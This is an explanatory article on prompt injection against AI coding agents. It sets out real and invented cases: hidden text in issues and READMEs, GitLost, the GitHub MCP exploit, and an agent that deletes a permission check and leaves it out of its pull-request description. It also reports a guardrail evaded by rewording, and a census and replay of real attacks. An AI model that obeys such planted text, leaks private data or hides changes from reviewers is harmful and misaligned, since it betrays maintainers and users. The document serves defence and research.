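# AI coding agents, injected vulnerabilities and code review

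## How an injected instruction can reach the code

AI coding agents read a codebase, edit its files and run commands to carry out software tasks such as fixing bugs, adding features and writing tests. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than the developer who set the task, and some of them may be hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent should only read, and the agent follows them. It may then leak a password, run a harmful command or write a security flaw into the program. Software projects already guard against bad code through code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before the project accepts it. Whether review helps against a misled agent depends largely on what the agent does and when.

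### The agent and the project it works on

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session, in which a developer types a short request and the assistant reads files, plans the work, opens a terminal, installs components, runs tests and changes code. The assistant combines a language model, which only produces text, with a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness controls what the model reads, which tools it has and which actions need a person's approval. When the model outputs a request for a file search or a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

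Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend into one another. One request can set off many rounds. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the main output of the company's coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the developer's machine, and the closing message only signals the end of the turn. Each new prompt includes earlier parts of the conversation, so a sentence that the agent read early on can still influence what it does later.

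A project's code is kept in a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, an issue is a bug report, request or question attached to a repository. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, but only the owner and chosen collaborators can see a private repository. A contributor who wants to change the code usually works on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main one untouched, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the main version. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, can approve the proposal, ask for revisions or reject it. Merging adds the changes to the main code.

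Most projects also have a build pipeline, a set of automatic jobs that test, check and publish the code. In GitHub's pipeline service, a new issue or pull request can start a job, and a merge can send the new version straight to users. These jobs can often use secrets (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems).

Teams can now assign an issue to an agent much as they would to a colleague, and GitHub reports that agents already rank among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations.

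People want more from code review than catching mistakes. *Software Engineering at Google* describes a process in which almost every change needs another engineer to agree that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. Google sees correctness as an obvious benefit of review but not the primary one; it cares more that the code stays comprehensible as it grows. It also treats review as one of several layers of defence, so review need not be perfect. Bacchelli and Bird found something similar at Microsoft in their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the top motive for review, but only a small proportion of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects, and most of those concerned minor logic errors. Review of this kind may still stop a deliberate flaw, but it can't be assumed to do so reliably.

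### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The weakness begins with how a prompt is assembled. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this with a bug-fixing agent. The model receives *p || d*, the developer's instruction *p* joined end to end with the bug report *d*, and computes its response from the whole. Nothing in that operation stops *d* from containing instructions of its own. Commercial products assemble prompts in much the same way. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes how the text of an issue is combined with other relevant context to form the prompt.

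SQL injection was a comparable problem in older software, and programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box, and the database executes them. A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before the outsider's text is added, so the database can only treat that text as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this remedy does not carry over to prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate commands from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

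David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches the same view from a practical security perspective in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C points out that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. On this account, developers can make an attack less likely or less damaging but may never be able to rule it out.

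Chat models receive text with role tags, which label each passage as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool such as a file reader. Training is supposed to make the model obey the user and treat tool text only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels carry through to the model's internal workings. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open models, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put messages from real users under the tool tag. The classifiers still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user, because the activations depended mostly on how the text sounded.

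The agent also obeyed an injected command more often when the command registered more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make a web-reading agent send out a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except a small open one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

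Could better training close the gap altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee perfect prevention in models that process trusted and untrusted text through one shared representation. One step of the proof concerns the task of working out, from the model's internal representation of a text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

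P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted texts have identical distributions of representations to 1 when the two distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. For individual words the overlap is certain, since "write" or "should" can occur in an instruction and in a bug report alike. For the representations deeper in the network, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than derive it.

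The theorem rules out zero error, but the error could still be small in practice. A TV of 0.98 would bring it down to 1%. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run. A harness can block a network connection no matter what the model has read, but blocking a bad edit is much harder because the developer asked the agent to edit the code.

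### An invented case

An outsider with an ordinary account could open an issue in a public project that makes a document-sharing program. The issue describes a real bug that makes uploads fail when a file name contains an accented letter. Further down, in the tone of routine project guidance, the outsider asks that the fix also remove the check on whether a visitor has permission to open a document.

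A careful reader might notice that passage, but an attacker can also hide it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) studied text that GitHub does not display to people but that agents receive in full. A maintainer and an agent can therefore read different versions of the same report. GitHub filters hidden characters and invisible comments out of what it passes to its own cloud agent, but such a filter does not remove a visible sentence in a long report that everyone skims.

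A maintainer reproduces the upload bug and assigns the issue to an agent. Some products let only trusted people start the agent. GitHub's cloud agent, for example, responds only to users with write access and never receives comments from anyone else. But this maintainer has write access, so assigning the issue gives the agent the outsider's text along with the task.

The agent searches the code, repairs the handling of accented letters and deletes the permission check. It runs the tests, which pass because none of them tries to open a document without permission. The agent then opens a pull request, where it describes the upload fix accurately but doesn't mention the deleted check.

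The change does not affect anyone yet. GitHub's agent can write to a single branch and open a draft pull request, but it cannot approve or merge one. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. In the invented case, automatic scans for known kinds of weakness find nothing. A second maintainer reads the change, confirms that uploads now work and reaches the deleted lines. The attack fails if the reviewer asks why they are gone. But if the reviewer assumes the deletion is just tidying up, the project merges the change, the build pipeline publishes a new version, and strangers can open other people's documents.

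### Harm at once and harm through merged code

Suppose the report had asked the agent to send a secret to an outside address. An agent with access to the secret and the internet could do so while working on the bug, before any pull request existed. Even if the reviewer later rejected every line of the change, the attacker would still have the secret. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot, where a successful injection produces harmful text that the user can read and reject.

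Nakibly and Babo found a real injection attempt from July 2026 in the public repository of Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool. Maintainers saw an ordinary crash report, but it contained hidden text instructing the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports to expose an access token. That agent sorts issues, so there was no proposed change for a reviewer to examine.

Leaks and vulnerable code call for different protection. GitHub restricts its agent's internet access to guard against leaks. For vulnerable code, it relies on security scans, an AI reviewer and a person who decides whether to merge the code.

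Some cases fall in between, because code can do damage as soon as somebody runs it, and a build pipeline may run proposed code to test it. By default, GitHub therefore holds back pipeline jobs on its agent's pull requests until a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. Liu and colleagues add that taking away an agent's terminal does not fully solve the problem, because the agent can write harmful commands into source files that a developer later runs as part of normal work. If the developer runs those files before anyone reviews them, review comes too late to prevent the harm, as it does with the leaked secret.

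### The chance that an attempt succeeds

For an attempt to end in merged vulnerable code, the text has to reach the agent, the agent has to obey, and review has to miss the result:

P(merged vulnerable code) = P(text reaches agent) × P(agent obeys) × P(review misses the flaw)

Each factor is conditional on the one before. The second is the probability that an agent that has received the injected text obeys it and succeeds in writing the flaw. Researchers estimate this with a compliance rate, the share of injected instructions that an agent carries out. The third is the probability that reviewers miss the flaw in a change that contains it. This is one minus the catch rate, the share of vulnerabilities that reviewers find. Experiments have measured catch rates, but a rate for accidental bugs may not apply, because an attacker can choose a flaw that is easy to overlook.

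To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose the text always reaches the agent (1), the agent obeys one time in ten (0.1), and review misses half of the resulting flaws (0.5). The chance of success is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. But filing another report takes the attacker very little effort. If twenty attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

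That calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose that the 10% arises because one project in ten uses an agent that always obeys, while the other nine use agents that never do. Twenty attempts on a single randomly chosen project would then have only about a 10% chance of any success, because repeated attempts would not help against the other nine. Twenty attempts spread over twenty randomly chosen projects would again have a 64% chance of at least one success. Reviewers also learn from earlier attempts, so a project that catches one suspicious change may block the account and look harder at the next change.

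The chance of immediate harm doesn't depend on the third factor, the share of flaws that review misses. With the same invented figures, a single attempt to extract a secret succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. If better review cut the share of missed flaws from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of merging vulnerable code would fall from 5% to 1% per attempt, but the chance of losing the secret would stay at 10%.

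## Who can put text in front of the agent: public and private codebases

An injection can only work if the hostile text reaches the agent. In the invented case this was easy, because the document-sharing project was public and anyone with an account could file a bug report. The outsider could not have opened the issue in a private repository, which is a good reason to think agents are safer to use on private codebases. However, an agent working on private code also reads text from outside, and one with wide permissions can leak private material through a public page.

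### What an agent reads and who writes it

Nakibly and Babo distinguish text on GitHub by who writes it and whose agent reads it. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it, so the project is the likely victim. Maintainers write the README, the introductory page of a repository, and visitors' agents read it, for example when a developer asks a coding assistant to add the project's library to another program. So even a README that a colleague wrote and the project reviewed carefully can be a stranger's work to another team.

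The table shows who can write each main kind of text the agent might read, assuming the usual settings on a site like GitHub. Dependencies are outside packages that a program relies on. Connected tools are services that the agent can query, such as error trackers, chat systems and databases.

| Text | Who can write it: public codebase | Who can write it: private codebase | Review before the agent reads it |
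|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Anyone with an account | Accounts with access to the repository, and any system that files reports automatically | Usually none |
| Pull requests | Anyone with an account | Accounts with access to the repository | Often none, since an agent may be the first reader |
| Comments | Anyone with an account, unless maintainers lock the discussion | Accounts with access to the repository | Usually none |
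| Merged code and documentation | Anyone whose change a maintainer accepts | Approved accounts | Yes, if the project requires review |
| Instruction files (such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as trusted guidance) | As for merged code, though a pull request can carry an altered copy | Approved accounts | Yes once merged, not in an unmerged change |
| Dependencies | The outside developers who publish them | The same outside developers | Perhaps in their own project, rarely in full by the team that installs them |
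| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | None |
| Output of connected tools | Whoever runs the tool or can write to the service behind it | The same, which may include customers and suppliers | Rarely |

For dependencies, web pages and connected tools, making the codebase private changes almost nothing about who the authors are.

An agent also reads the descriptions of its connected tools, which are a less obvious source of text. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other services, and each tool's description helps the model decide when to use it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* recounts a Microsoft example in which an outside supplier keeps a tool's visible name and summary but rewrites its description to instruct the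 agent to fetch data on unpaid invoices and attach it to its next request to that tool. The user may see only a task that finished normally. The example concerns a finance agent, but a coding agent with MCP tools reads the same kind of description, and a supplier could change one after a team had approved the tool.

### The argument for private codebases

Suppose an agent works only on a private codebase, and a colleague has reviewed every change merged into it, including changes to the instruction files. Only people known to the organisation can file issues or comments there, and they have jobs or contracts to lose. An attacker would have to steal an account, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier to put text in front of this agent, all of which are far harder than typing a bug report. Repeated attempts also become riskier, because each one leaves a trace under a name that the organisation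 can look up.

GitHub has built much of this reasoning into Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets teams describe automatic jobs in plain language and have an agent carry them out. The feature filters the GitHub text that the agent reads, ranking each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. Anything on the main branch counts as "merged", whoever wrote it. Text by owners, members and collaborators counts as "approved". Text by past and first-time contributors counts as "unapproved", and text from accounts with no connection to the project ranks lower still. By default, the filter withholds everything below "approved" in public repositories, but it is off in private ones, where every item counts as "approved".

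GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that trust comes from maintainers' endorsement, so a change that a maintainer has merged deserves more trust than a passing comment. This approach doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording, which attackers can always rephrase.

The defaults are a sensible way to keep strangers out, but they barely distinguish among people inside. A contractor who joined yesterday gets the same rank as the lead developer. Setting a private repository's threshold to "approved" would remove almost nothing, because everything there already qualifies unless the team has blocked its author or marked it down. A team could require "merged" instead, but then the agent could not read the open bug reports it might have to fix.

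### Text from outside a private codebase

The argument assumes that the agent reads only the codebase, but developers often want an agent to look things up, and a web page can contain instructions just as an issue can. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's AI-assisted code editor. The attacker needed no access to the developer's repository. Instead, the instructions were hidden in a web guide to integrating some software, in type too small for a person to notice. The model behind the editor collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace, then sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

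An agent without web access may still read the source code and documentation of installed packages, written by people outside the team. A company that copies customer complaints into a private issue tracker also lets outsiders put text in front of the agent, even though the customers cannot log in. Whether this matters depends on whether the harness distinguishes customers' text from employees' text. A rule that ranks every private item alike would lose that distinction.

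### Insiders and stolen accounts

An attacker with a stolen password or token can get into a repository that is closed to strangers. GitHub (2026) reported in July that recent attacks had used stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious jobs to build pipelines, and that these jobs then stole more credentials. GitHub now holds suspicious jobs until someone with write access approves them in a logged-in web session, which an attacker with only a stolen token should not be able to do. This protection covered public repositories when it was introduced. GitHub Next concedes that its text filter will still rank malicious comments as "approved" if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and leaves them across a repository.

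Someone with such an account could propose bad code themselves, although a reviewer would still have to accept it. One reason to use an agent instead is that it may have permissions the account lacks. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more rights than the person addressing it uses those rights on that person's behalf. For example, an employee who can open one project may be able to write a sentence that an agent reads while working for a manager who can open fifty. Inside an organisation, the relevant comparison is therefore between what the author of a text may see and what the agent reading it may see.

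### What a colleague's review covers

Review normally applies to changes in files. Nobody approves an issue or a comment before it appears, so in a private codebase the only safeguard is trust in the people who write them. A colleague is much more likely to have read merged text, but may still miss an injected instruction. Reviewers mostly check whether a change works and whether others will understand it, and they may take a stray sentence of guidance in a long documentation page for clumsy writing.

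A person may also see less than the agent receives. Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text, including comments that GitHub never displays, invisible characters and words in the same colour as the page background. What a person sees depends on where they read the file. GitHub's website strips out some styling that could conceal text, but package registries, documentation sites and code editor previews may apply it. Two people can therefore see different versions of the same README, and neither version matches what the agent receives.

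Hidden text can also get past GitHub's filter, because maintainers can let an outsider's item through. Depending on the settings, adding a label or a thumbs-up raises the whole item to "approved". A maintainer who has read only the displayed page therefore also approves any hidden text, unless the harness removes it first. A team that relies on these approvals should either strip out hidden text or have its reviewers read the raw text.

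### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, published an attack that used a public issue to reach a private repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes the Agentic Workflow that made it possible. The workflow started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

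In the public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Along with ordinary content, it asked for the text of README files from elsewhere in the organisation. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched one README from a public repository and another from a private repository, then posted both in a comment that anyone could read. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), no person approved the agent's actions. The researchers also targeted a third repository, but it had no README.

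GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording until a small change made the model answer instead of refusing. An outsider could do the same, since filing another issue takes little effort. Levi writes that the attacker needed no access or credentials. The attacker did need none from the victim's organisation, but opening an issue requires an ordinary GitHub account.

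The demonstration leaked only one introductory file from a private test repository, but the agent's permissions were much broader. An agent that can read every repository in an organisation can, in principle, leak other files from them in the same way. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions, combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, and notes that GitHub had designed the product with prompt injection in mind.

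GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes serious precautions in the design: keeping passwords and keys away from the agent, passing its internet traffic through a firewall, and holding its proposed comments and pull requests until automatic checks have examined them. Those checks can limit the kinds and number of actions the agent takes, and can remove web addresses and secrets from its text. But the GitLost agent leaked ordinary prose in a single comment that the workflow allowed, so it didn't need a password or an outside server. Such precautions are much less effective when the private information looks like any other writing and the agent is allowed to reply in public.

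The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that Noma had proposed a note in GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a part-time chief technology officer, who argued that a private repository had only ever been an organisational boundary. On this view, the boundary held while every reader was a human employee, but it breaks when an agent reads private code and also answers strangers. An agent that can read only the private repository and has nowhere public to write leaves the boundary largely in place.

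### The GitHub connector and Azure DevOps

GitLost had a close predecessor. In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, attacked an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant read and change repositories on its user's behalf. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who owns several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. The attacker files an issue on the public repository. When the owner makes a routine request for the assistant to look at the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's text, collects information from the private repositories and puts it into a pull request on the public one. In the demonstration this information included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

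The attacker again needed only an ordinary GitHub account, but had to wait for the owner to ask the assistant about the issues. The assistant, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, so an attentive owner had a chance to stop the attack. Invariant Labs observe that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. They also stress that the connector's code had no flaw to patch. Each tool worked as intended, and the harm came from the assistant using them in that order on a stranger's instructions.

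An attack reported in July 2026 does not require a public repository, only access to a single project in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where companies keep code and manage projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that someone with that access can place a hidden comment in the description of a pull request. When a reviewer has an agent examine that pull request, the agent may follow the comment and use the reviewer's permissions to reach sensitive data. Protection against such text was uneven. The attacker needs more access than in the GitHub cases, since a complete stranger has no project to write in, but a contractor, a junior employee or someone who stole either one's password would have enough.

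In each case, the agent could read far more than the one place where the attacker could write. If its access had been limited to that place, it would have had little worth stealing, even if it had followed all of the attacker's instructions.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a simple test for this danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

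- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The GitHub connector was a single tool that could read strangers' issues, access private repositories and create public pull requests. Besides sending messages, an agent can also communicate externally by loading an image or offering the user a link, either of which can pass information to whoever runs the site.

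Willison is sceptical of products that promise to detect injections. A filter that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security because attackers keep trying. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid putting the whole trifecta together.

A public project's code is not secret, so any private data must come from elsewhere, such as publishing keys in the build pipeline, other repositories under the same account or files on a maintainer's computer. Every issue filed by an outsider brings in untrusted content. The agent can usually send data out even with the internet blocked, because its comments and pull requests are public. An agent that can see only the public code and has no keys has nothing confidential to leak. If the same agent gets a token for the whole organisation, it has all three parts of the trifecta, as happened in GitLost.

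In a private project, the code itself is private data. If the agent has web access, the web supplies the other two elements needed for theft, because a page can contain instructions and a request to a page can carry stolen text. The attack on Antigravity worked this way. A private project whose agent has web access may therefore be more exposed to theft than a public project with a tightly restricted agent, even if no outsider can access the private project on GitHub.

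A private project is much safer if the agent has no web access. Untrusted content then has to come through a dependency, a connected tool or someone with an account, and the agent loses the simplest way to send data out. The remaining risk is that the agent writes private data somewhere an attacker can read it. A stranger might find it in a public repository that the same agent serves. An insider who can open only one project could read it in a comment there, so "external" has to mean outside the group allowed to see the data, even if everyone involved works for the same company.

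An agent that passes the trifecta test for data theft can still be tricked into adding a vulnerability. The attacker needs the agent to read hostile text and to have permission to edit files. No private data has to leave the project, because the project delivers the flaw to its users when it publishes the next version. Blocking web access therefore does more to prevent leaks from a private project than to prevent bad code, although it removes one source of hostile instructions.

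### Limiting what the agent may read and write

Exposure depends on who can write the text that reaches the agent and on what the agent can access. The labels "public" and "private" only roughly indicate either. They describe who can open the repository, but not which web pages the agent visits, which other repositories it can read or where it can post. A team can control these directly, though restricting them makes the agent somewhat less useful.

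One option is to hide strangers' text from the agent. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to its connector in December 2025, about six months after Invariant Labs' demonstration. In a public repository, this mode shows the agent only content written by people who have permission to change the repository's code. It would have kept the attacker's issue in the demonstration away from the agent. It would also hide every genuine bug report written by an ordinary user, so it suits an agent that tidies up code better than one that sorts incoming reports.

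Another defence is to inspect outgoing data. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning the connector's traffic with public repositories for passwords and keys. This closes a common route for stolen credentials. It would probably not have caught a salary or a plan to emigrate, which have no recognisable format.

Invariant Labs suggest restricting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has opened the public game's repository could not open the private ones, whatever instructions the issue contains. This works without having to identify hostile text. But work often spans several repositories, for instance when a change to a shared library requires a matching change in the programs that use it.

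A more flexible method, known as decentralised information flow control, attaches labels to data and to the agent. GitHub Next base their filter on it. Each resource *r* carries a set of secrecy tags S(r), recording which private sources its contents come from, and a set of integrity tags I(r), recording how far people have vetted it. The agent *a* has its own sets, where S(a) lists the private sources it may read and I(a) is the minimum vetting it requires. The rules are:

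Read allowed if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a)

Write allowed if S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a)

An agent that may read a private payroll repository has S(a) = {payroll}. A public comment has no secrecy tags, so its tag set does not contain {payroll} and the agent may not write the comment. This rule would have stopped the GitLost leak even though the injection had succeeded. It also stops the agent from posting harmless public replies, so a team would need a separate agent, without access to payroll, to answer strangers. GitHub Next say that their system so far records secrecy tags without enforcing them, so the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

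The integrity half of the write rule is relevant to planted vulnerabilities. An agent that accepts strangers' issues as input has a low minimum I(a), and the main branch has high integrity, so a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from changing that branch directly. The agent could still write a low-integrity proposal for a person to review. Merging the proposal would then give it the same integrity as trusted code, based on whatever the reviewer had noticed.

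## How often attacks on agents appear on GitHub

Security companies used GitLost and the attack on GitHub's connector to demonstrate that a stranger's issue can make an agent act against its owner, but these demonstrations don't show how often strangers try. In a November 2026 census, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments, and two million README files, for text that GitHub hides from people but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks in the issues and pull requests, about one in every 3.3 million items searched, and four more in README files. Most of the hidden text aimed at AI systems came from projects managing their own agents.

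### How the search worked

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They took another 47.6 million items, including comments and dating back to August 2025, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues that the direct collection found, so their data covers comments much less thoroughly than new issues.

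Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases that might indicate an injection, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. Of the 123 matches left after basic filtering, 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and others came from developers discussing prompt injection or testing their defences against it. A phrase search also misses attacks in different words or another language, so they looked for concealment instead.

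Their detector searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which are notes in the underlying text that the web page never displays. These have many innocent uses, so 4.9 million items still contained hidden text after a filter had removed the usual markers left by bots. A fast AI model screened all of these items, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and a stronger model re-examined the flagged ones. Both models received an item's title and hidden text, but not its visible body.

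| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| With hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 |
| After removal of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template step removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects supply a form for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies its text into each one. Projects often put guidance in HTML comments within the form so that it doesn't show on the finished page. If one of these comments asks AI agents to identify themselves, every contributor who uses the form appears to have hidden an instruction. Nakibly and Babo fetched each version of the projects' forms since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text. In 7,890 cases, all of the hidden text came from a form, so the person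 who posted the item had not written it.

People then read each of the remaining 5,251 items in full and looked at its repository. They counted an item as an attack only if its text was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. They did not count owners testing agents in their own repositories or harmless probes openly presented as security tests.

The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of those were real. The other 11 attacks were among items the model had put in a milder category. Without manual review, the census would have reported more than twenty times as many attacks. Reviewers could only check the items the models passed on to them, so the count leaves out any attack that wasn't apparent from the title or the hidden text.

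### What most of the hidden text was for

Two thirds of the confirmed findings (1,519 of 2,281) came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Findings of this kind rose about fivefold between June and September 2026, from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend.

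Another 374 findings steered what an AI system wrote. Often a team was just setting the language or tone of its AI reviewer, and 43 of these notes were requests for reviews in Japanese. Some contained plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. The remaining 345 non-attacks were defensive. Most were instructions for contributors' agents to leave certain parts of a pull request for a person to fill in, or to state which model they were. A few were traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to the title, which would expose a contribution written by a machine.

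Attackers could exploit the coordination notes because anyone who can comment on a public project can type the same words. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. An outsider could forge an approval if the software that reads the notes doesn't check who wrote them. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects make that check, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes.

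### Who attacked whom, and why

Most of the attacks were aimed at something other than bad code. In 19 of the 43, attackers tried to steal secrets, such as the access token of the agent's build job. In another 16 they tried to use the agent's privileges for some other task, and in eight they tried to forge its verdict. In one of those eight, the attacker left a false note in a Microsoft project saying that an issue had already passed review and instructing the agent that sorts incoming reports to let it through.

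One account created 11 of the side jobs by filing the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that picked up the work to follow the account and give its projects stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". If the 11 copies count as one attack, the total falls from 43 to 33.

One of the other side jobs closely resembles the invented upload report because it also combined a legitimate task with a hidden change. A small game bot on the chat service Discord turns its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One request for a new command included a hidden addition that would award the requester a million game points each time someone used the command. The request also asked the agent to keep this from reviewers.

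The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these were aimed at agents that sort issues, five at agents in build pipelines and two at agents that review code. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. Nineteen attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company.

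This concentration makes the average of one in 3.3 million a poor guide to a single project's risk. Most projects received no detected attacks, while Google's Gemini CLI received four in under six months. A well-known project that visibly lets an agent handle new issues should expect attempts. Attempts are probably very rare for little-known projects without such an agent, although small projects whose owners use coding agents were also targeted.

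Of the 43 attacks, 13 came from the repository owner's own account, including the 11 bait issues. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. Few attackers had opened an account just to carry out the attack. The accounts that still exist had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks would have sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an injection worked, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets. That seems right for measuring what agents face, but the number of people with criminal intent may be well below 43.

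When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. One had been edited and eight had been deleted. The attacker's own account had deleted seven of the eight, all bait issues, and only one targeted project had taken an attack down. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closing them does not remove the text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read them.

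The four attacks in README files were two distinct attacks, each found in a project and in a renamed copy of it. One was an instruction for visitors' AI models to buy a digital token, added by the project's own lead developer. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long installation and training procedure without asking the user to confirm. A further search of 250,000 README files from newly created repositories found no attacks.

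### Replaying the attacks against five models

The census records attempts, but not whether any of them worked. To estimate how dangerous the attacks were, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 to five current models, which played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. Each model could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. Nakibly and Babo simulated these tools, recording the calls without carrying them out.

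OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. It complied with four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, but none of the 16 that asked for side jobs. Seven of the eight failures happened when it was acting as an agent that sorts issues. Projects have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for that role because the agent runs on every new issue.

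The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and three versions of Anthropic's Claude, never complied, but resisting sometimes kept them from completing the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. An outsider might exploit this to stop an agent from processing a report, though that would do much less harm than stealing a token.

Each attack was tried only once on each model, so a vulnerable model could pass by chance. A model with a 5% chance of obeying each attack would resist all 43 about 11% of the time (0.95^43 ≈ 0.11), but would still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. The wording of the attacks was also fixed, whereas Levi got past GitHub's guardrails in GitLost by trying different phrasings.

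The replay used simulated tools and ended after the first response, whereas a real agent might inspect a few files before it obeys. It also gave each agent short, typical instructions instead of the target project's own, and it left out the project's permissions and safeguards. These differences could make a real attack easier or harder. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by running attacks in live build pipelines.

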